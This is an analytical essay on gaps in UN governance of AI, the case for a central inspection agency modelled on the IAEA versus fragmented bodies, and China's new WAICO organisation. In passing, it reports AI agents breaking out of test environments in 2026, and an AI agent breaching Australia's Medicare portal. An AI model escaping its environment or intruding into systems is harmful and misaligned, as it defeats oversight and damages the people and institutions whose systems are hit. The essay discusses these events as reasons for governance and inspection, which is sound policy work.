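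If refusal is the cause, naming a lead agency would change very little, and the gap should persist even where one body has clear authority. The same governments would probably object whichever institution handled the issue, and let information flow only through channels they control.

Emergency response is the gap best explained by states' refusal to accept global governance. No other UN body has the Security Council's power to make binding decisions on AI, and none disputes its right to use that power. If divided mandates were the problem, the UN should be strongest here. But the country with the most leading AI developers told the Council that it did not want global governance. The Council also lacks the technical staff to judge an AI emergency, though its members could lend or hire experts if they agreed on the need.

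The lack of verification is also consistent with refusal, though more clearly by governments than by companies. Checking a developer's claims can expose trade secrets and military uses, and Accascina writes that neither the United States nor China shows much interest in opening its laboratories. Amodei, by contrast, told the Council he wanted states to be able to assess frontier models. His request may be sincere, but he risked little by making it, since the American government was sure to oppose new international structures. Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that companies had called for governments to act together on safety but had "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discussed AI.

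The evidence on testing is weaker. Developers already let two governments test their models, so they can tolerate outside testers, at least those from friendly governments that could otherwise regulate them. There is no well-known case of a UN body asking a developer for the same access and being refused. Such a request would probably have failed anyway because the UN lacks the staff. No UN agency could currently do the testing, so this is not a volunteer's dilemma, in which capable agencies leave a job to one another.

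Neither explanation fits safety thresholds neatly. Too many bodies may recommend one, including several UN bodies, the G20, the Shanghai organisation and the national institutes, but there is no agreement on what the threshold should be or who should enforce it. Having so many forums makes agreement harder, because a government that dislikes one draft can support another elsewhere. But merging the forums would not persuade Russia to accept international controls or the United States to accept a global structure.

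Divided mandates explain more about incident reporting than about other areas of AI safety. Bengio and Altman both asked the Council for shared reporting. The United States was discussing notification with China in the same week that it rejected global governance, so it does not oppose all sharing of incident information. Several UN bodies deal with related subjects, such as cyberattacks and cybercrime, but none is responsible for collecting reports about AI. Even in Australia, where a single government was responsible, the email went to the agency that ran the portal and took days to reach those responsible for AI safety and cyber security.

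States' refusal still explains part of the problem. They left incident-sharing out of the Global Dialogue's terms, which was a chance to decide where reports should go. The US government also chose a bilateral channel, which suggests that it wants to control who hears about failures at American companies. Nighat Dad, a Pakistani digital-rights lawyer who has advised the UN on AI, told Stokel-Walker that only a few AI companies and their host governments could slow the technology down. Those companies and governments also have most of the facts about incidents.

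One incident is not enough to determine how much weight each explanation deserves. States could run a better test by giving one body the job of receiving reports, with a common definition and a secure channel, and seeing whether developers used it. They could do this when the General Assembly reviews its AI bodies, which Oweke expects in 2027 or 2028, or sooner by passing a resolution. The lack of a recipient would prove to have been a large part of the problem if developers reported to the new body, but not if they kept telling only their home governments.

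Australia may provide an earlier test, because its government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. A law that made foreign developers report promptly when their agents entered Australian systems would show how much a middle-sized country can achieve by requiring disclosure on its own.

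## Would a single AI agency do better than many coordinated ones?

Having one existing body receive incident reports would be a small reform. Since 2023, several company heads and politicians have wanted a larger one, an international agency that could set rules for advanced AI and inspect the companies that build it. Critics expect such an agency to be slow, or doubt that the United States and China would submit to it. They would rather make better use of existing bodies.

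### What a central agency might gain and lose

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, set out six considerations drawn from the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements. They treated centralisation as a matter of degree and left open what a central body would cover. Such a body might deal only with the most dangerous uses of AI, or with the computing hardware behind all of them, so it would not have to take over the ILO's work on hiring software or WHO's on medical devices.

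They expected a central body to have more political power over states and other institutions. When environmental treaties overlap, none has to defer to the UN Environment Programme, and the results can be perverse. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. States took almost thirty years to correct this. By contrast, negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with the World Trade Organization (WTO). But the WTO's power depended partly on American support. Its appeals body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

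A single agency should also be more efficient and make it easier for small states and campaign groups to take part. Separate bodies compete for the same scarce machine-learning specialists, and few delegations can follow meetings all over the world. Meetings can also overlap, as in July 2026, when Geneva hosted four AI and digital programmes in the same week. The savings could be modest, though, since even halving the administrative costs of twelve climate funds would free less than 4% of the money they provide.

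One argument against centralisation is that it can be slow. States spent three years negotiating the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which then took another eight years to come into force. In 1947, 19 countries agreed to cut tariffs by 26% after eight months of talks, but the trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Cihon and his colleagues expected talks on AI to be especially slow because a few states hold most of the technology and companies know more about it than governments do.

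A central agency could also be hard to adapt when the problem it handles changes. Lobbyists would have only one institution to win over, and a failed agency might stay in place and block better ones. Having many agencies only partly protects against lobbying, since a rich company can send people to every meeting and a small charity cannot. Cihon and colleagues suggested periodic renegotiation or sunset clauses, though the Climate Investment Funds outlived their sunset clause.

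The fourth consideration is a trade-off between having many members and having strict rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change kept its legal obligations light so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States has since left twice. But a smaller group does not guarantee stricter rules. Canada and France proposed an expert panel on AI in 2018, which the United States blocked at the G7. Its successor, the Global Partnership on AI, opened in 2020 with 15 founding countries and without China. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) found that the partnership had made little progress towards meaningful agreements.

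A central agency might prevent forum shopping, which can do good as well as harm. Campaigners against landmines abandoned slow, consensus-based talks and won a ban through a separate treaty in 1997. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have threatened to do the same. But forum shopping mainly benefits the powerful, since the United States has led most of the successful moves from one forum to another.

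The evidence on policy coordination, the last of the six, is also mixed. A central body can prevent contradictory rules, but separate institutions sometimes become compatible without one, as trade agreements did over decades before the WTO absorbed many of them. Cihon and his colleagues also pointed out that computing power and data affect nearly every use of AI, so common rules are more valuable for these inputs than for any one application.

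They concluded that a badly designed central agency could be worse than fragmentation, and that before deciding, governments should watch whether AI bodies contradict one another, cooperate, and fill gaps. Six years later, open contradictions between UN texts on AI are rare, perhaps because most of them are vague. Cooperation is common, at least if interagency groups count. Gap-filling has gone worst, since states have created a scientific panel and a dialogue but have given no UN body the means to test a frontier model or the job of collecting incident reports.

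### The atomic energy model

The best-known plan for a central agency is modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces the plan to spring 2023, when OpenAI cofounders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed such a body for "superintelligence efforts", meaning attempts to build AI far more capable than people. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea.

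The IAEA helps countries use nuclear technology for power and medicine and checks that they do not divert material to weapons. A state declares its nuclear material and sites. Inspectors then measure the material and leave cameras and seals to detect tampering between visits. If the state breaks its obligations, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council.

An AI agency could work similarly. Governments would declare their largest data centres, and inspectors would check how many advanced chips each one held and what kind of model the developer was training. If the model exceeded an agreed level of computing power or ability, it would have to pass safety tests before the developer could continue.

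The main argument for a single international agency is that rival countries need inspectors they both trust. An American company might accept a limit if it knew that Chinese companies were keeping to it, but neither government has much reason to believe the other's safety institute. Inspectors who answered to both governments could verify compliance. Separate national rules also protect people only as well as the weakest of them, since an AI agent that escapes control in one country can break into computers in another. And because a single agency would have both the responsibility and the staff, it could not leave the work to someone else, as agencies do in the volunteer's dilemma.

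These arguments have gained force since 2023. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a treaty to halt work on superintelligence and monitor large collections of chips. They expect superintelligence to be fatal if anyone builds it soon. The AI agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026 gave governments a more ordinary reason to want inspectors, one that does not depend on this forecast. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, argues that because private companies do most AI development, only global regulation will be adequate, and that the UN should have provided it.

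Roberts and colleagues argued, among other objections to the nuclear comparison, that AI lacks the same physical bottlenecks. Uranium is hard to enrich and can be counted, while anyone who obtains a trained model can copy the file. This is a strong objection to an agency that tries to control how models spread. It is a weaker objection to one that inspects training, because the largest models still need many advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Better training methods could make inspection less effective too, by letting developers build equally capable models with fewer chips.

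The researchers also thought that an agency would need unprecedented powers, including access to what private companies were developing. This objection is weaker now that such powers exist within one legal system: the European Commission can demand access to models that companies sell in the EU. The IAEA also inspects privately run power stations, because their governments have agreed to it. Private ownership makes inspection harder, but the home government's consent is decisive.

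There are also two political objections to a single agency. Large technology companies would have more to gain from influencing it than the nuclear industry had from influencing the IAEA, and the agency would depend on them for expertise. States also disagree about which harms from AI matter most. Fear of nuclear war united the IAEA's founders, but the agency, which began in 1957, gained substantial powers only after states concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

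A deeper problem with the analogy is that the IAEA mainly restrained countries other than the United States and the Soviet Union, which is why those two could support it. The treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, while the others promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections of all their nuclear material. An AI agency would have to begin by restraining the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are.

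The IAEA has also been slow to correct its weaknesses. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the agency was checking the sites Iraq had declared. States did not agree on a model for wider inspections until 1997, and each country then had to accept it separately. An AI agency that took six years to respond to a new way of hiding a training run would spend most of that time inspecting the wrong things.

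### The case for accepting fragmentation

Roberts and his colleagues preferred to strengthen the existing institutions, which they called a weak regime complex. These institutions had some links but mostly worked separately, and their agreements had little substance. All the G20 countries endorse fairness in AI, for example, but European rules restrict facial recognition while China permits systems that recognise a person's ethnicity. By 2023, fewer than a quarter of the states that adopted UNESCO's Recommendation on AI ethics had worked with the agency to implement it.

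They wanted these bodies to align their targets, share information and find ways to settle conflicts, guided by an authoritative expert body. They suggested that the OECD could fill in on economic and social questions until the UN had such a body, ideally at the request of the more representative G20, as the OECD had done on international tax. Their precedent was climate policy, where governments relied more on action by individual states, cities and companies, backed by a shared scientific assessment, after the 2009 Copenhagen summit failed to produce a comprehensive deal.

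The UN's Scientific Panel now supplies part of what Roberts and colleagues asked for. The climate funds are a less encouraging precedent for coordination, because they produced a joint website and a joint report much more readily than common procedures. Roberts and colleagues also accepted that participants in a regime complex can shirk responsibilities or break promises, which is a serious weakness when the task is to stop a dangerous release.

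The Carnegie Endowment paper divides the work of a regime complex into four functions: building scientific understanding, setting norms and standards, sharing AI's benefits, and protecting collective security. Each function could have its own members. For instance, everyone might belong to a body that spreads the benefits, while a few capable countries handle a security problem and companies join governments in writing standards. Work on one function could proceed without agreement on another.

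The paper acknowledges that, without an authority over the whole, separate institutions can leave gaps or duplicate one another's work, and that states that dislike an institution can set up a competitor. It cites cyberspace as an example to avoid, since disagreement among the major powers has badly fragmented governance there. By late 2026, there were plenty of candidates for the first three functions, but collective security still depended on a Security Council whose permanent members disagreed about whether to act.

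The Bennett School's *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), a Cambridge policy paper that drew on 714 documents from the UN, the WTO, the OECD and NATO, recommends cooperation in one domain at a time instead of a comprehensive agreement on principles, in the expectation that practical successes will make further progress possible. Such documents are better evidence of organisations' aims than of which approaches work, but recent events give this approach some support. The EU obtained powers over frontier models without waiting for the rest of the world, and the United States has discussed incident notification directly with China.

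Probably the best argument for accepting fragmentation is that the measures with real force have come from governments acting alone or in small groups. But fragmentation offers little to a country with neither a large market nor a leading developer. Such a country may benefit from European rules or a deal between Washington and Beijing, but it has no say in either and no right to a warning. Cihon and colleagues point out that the problem may be geopolitical, not structural. If so, the same powers would keep disagreeing, whether in a new agency or in existing ones that coordinate better.

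### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

While scholars debated a central agency, China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, Xinhua reported.

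*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists the first 37 countries by region. It counts 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The 37 include Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa, but not the United States or any member of the European Union.

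WAICO's powers are modest. Magliveras, who reviewed the agreement article by article, lists WAICO's functions as matching members' needs with suppliers, building skills, aligning national strategies and technical standards, supporting open-source AI, and working with the UN and other organisations. It covers only civilian AI. One of its purposes is to address risks together, but none of these functions involves inspecting laboratories, testing models before release or collecting incident reports.

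A council of all WAICO's members will make its decisions, and a secretariat will carry them out. The council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum and tries to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 38 members, a quorum would be 26, and 18 votes would be enough even if all 26 voted. WAICO could therefore act with the support of fewer than half its members, which should make it quicker than a body where any single member can block a decision.

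Members will pay annual dues on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union. The organisation may also take money from other governments, companies and individuals if the council approves, and earn income from joint projects. Dues would give it a steadier income than UNAIDS has had, but company donations would raise the same worries about influence as at the UN.

The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China was the first to ratify, when its legislature approved the agreement on 6 November in a decision that Xinhua published. Magliveras warns that an organisation with three members could be little more than a bilateral arrangement, since two of them would form a quorum. The low threshold lets WAICO start early, but signing required little of governments, and the number that ratify will better show how many want it.

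WAICO competes with the UN bodies in the work they prefer, such as technical standards, training and policy discussion. It may also compete for the governments that Guterres hoped to help through his fund and training network. Guterres nevertheless attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of a Chinese initiative from 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He had reason to welcome it, because WAICO's agreement commits it to promote convergence with the UN's work and China supports a central role for the UN.

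The arrangement benefits China whatever the UN decides. China can argue for the UN in New York despite US resistance, while pursuing standards and training in Shanghai, where the United States has no vote. Poorer members gain another possible source of equipment and expertise, and can compare its terms with those of Western donors. SESEC considers it an open question whether this will produce real pluralism or lead members to adopt Chinese-led standards in practice. The answer may depend on whether members that accept the help can still combine Chinese products with those of other suppliers.

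WAICO's first year shows that states can found an AI organisation quickly if it requires little of them. A safety agency would have to require much more, including from countries outside WAICO. China is the only WAICO member with developers near the frontier, so even if WAICO had inspectors, they would not cover any American laboratory.

### Four designs compared

States that want UN bodies to do better on AI have four main options. They could rely on a coordination mechanism such as the existing Inter-Agency Working Group, set up a joint programme with its own board and budget, make one agency responsible for each task, or create a new central body. The table scores these options based on the record of the four earlier subjects, with "high" always the better score. The scores are rough because each design has only one or two close precedents.

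| Design | Authority | Money | Speed of setting up | Ease of closure | Consent of powerful states | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination mechanism | Low | Low | High | Medium | High | UN-Water could list duplicated work but not stop it |
| Joint programme | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | UNAIDS's board divided a shared budget, then refused to close on the Secretary-General's timetable |
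| Lead agency for each task | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | ICANN runs the Internet's naming system on fee income, without controlling the rest of the Internet |
| New central body | High, if states grant it | High, if donors pay | Low | Low | Low | The Green Climate Fund took five years to become fully operational, and older funds stayed open beside it |

A coordination mechanism suits work that agencies already want to do, such as sharing data or publishing a common guide. Closing such a mechanism can be harder than it looks. For example, the members of UN-Water's predecessor kept meeting after the UN disbanded it.

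A joint programme would help most where several agencies do similar work with separate funding. For example, UNESCO, UNDP and the ITU could run a single assessment of countries' readiness for AI and share the credit and the budget. But UNAIDS's history suggests that the agencies would still save their most attractive projects for their own donors unless the shared budget were large.

Naming a lead agency is cheap and quick, because a resolution may be enough, and it makes clear to the other agencies that only the lead will do the job. This approach suits incident reporting well. However, the agency needs enough income to do the work. ICANN collects fees, but a UN agency given a new task without new money could not do it. Powerful states may also accept an agency's lead on one task and reject it on another, as the United States has done with the ITU.

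Only a central body could inspect developers in several countries under one set of rules, but its high scores depend on conditions that do not currently hold. The Green Climate Fund was supposed to become the main climate fund, but it had no authority over the others, so it became one more fund among many. A new AI agency could end up in the same position unless states moved existing mandates into it.

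Making an agency easy to close is not as clearly good as the table implies. A mandate that lapses unless members renew it would avoid the fate of the Climate Investment Funds' sunset clause, but it would also give any state that could block renewal a regular chance to close a safety agency, perhaps just after the agency had criticised that state's companies. A fixed review date with renewal by a two-thirds vote would reduce both dangers.

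UN agencies have no common superior that could assign work among them, but British regulators have Parliament. Britain's competition, data protection and communications regulators set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2020, and the financial regulator joined in 2021. Like UN-Water, the forum cannot overrule its members. Its joint work has included a pilot service, started in 2024, that gave companies a single informal answer to questions involving several regulators. Parliament, however, can change what each regulator does. In 2023 it gave responsibility for online safety to Ofcom, the communications regulator, and required Ofcom to consult the data protection regulator on its codes of practice. A common superior therefore seems to help with overlaps, but it fills gaps only when it chooses to. Britain's AI Security Institute still depends on voluntary agreements to test frontier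 models, although Parliament could give it legal powers.

### Where the precedents stop helping

Governments run or regulate most water systems and clinics, so the UN could get much of what it needed on water and HIV by working with ministries. In AI, the important information is held by companies, which are not members of any UN body. The closest precedent is the Internet, where ICANN deals with private firms through contracts. Those contracts work because a company needs ICANN's approval to sell domain names under the main endings, such as .com. A UN agency has nothing comparable to withhold from an AI developer, but governments can restrict chip sales and control access to their markets. That control over market access is why the EU could impose obligations on American companies.

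The United States and China matter more in AI than any donor did in the earlier cases. When the United States froze its HIV aid, UNAIDS shrank, but other countries could continue their own programmes. If either the United States or China stays out of an AI agency, the agency cannot monitor a large part of frontier development, however many other countries join. Having only two dominant states could also make agreement simpler, because a deal that satisfied both would cover most leading developers, whereas a climate deal needs dozens of large emitters. During the Cold War, two hostile governments reached arms agreements when each feared the other's weapons more than it disliked inspection, but neither Washington nor Beijing has yet shown that it sees AI this way.

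AI is changing too quickly for past timetables to be a good guide. Less than four years passed between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the breach of Australia's Medicare portal by an AI agent, less time than the Green Climate Fund took to open fully. A treaty that named particular tests or a fixed amount of computing power could be out of date before enough states had ratified it. Negotiators could instead put lasting duties in the treaty, such as admitting inspectors and reporting incidents, and let a technical committee revise the thresholds. International bodies have approved technical texts quickly when compliance was voluntary, as the ITU did with a benchmark standard in 51 days. A committee whose decisions could stop a company's training run would face much more resistance.
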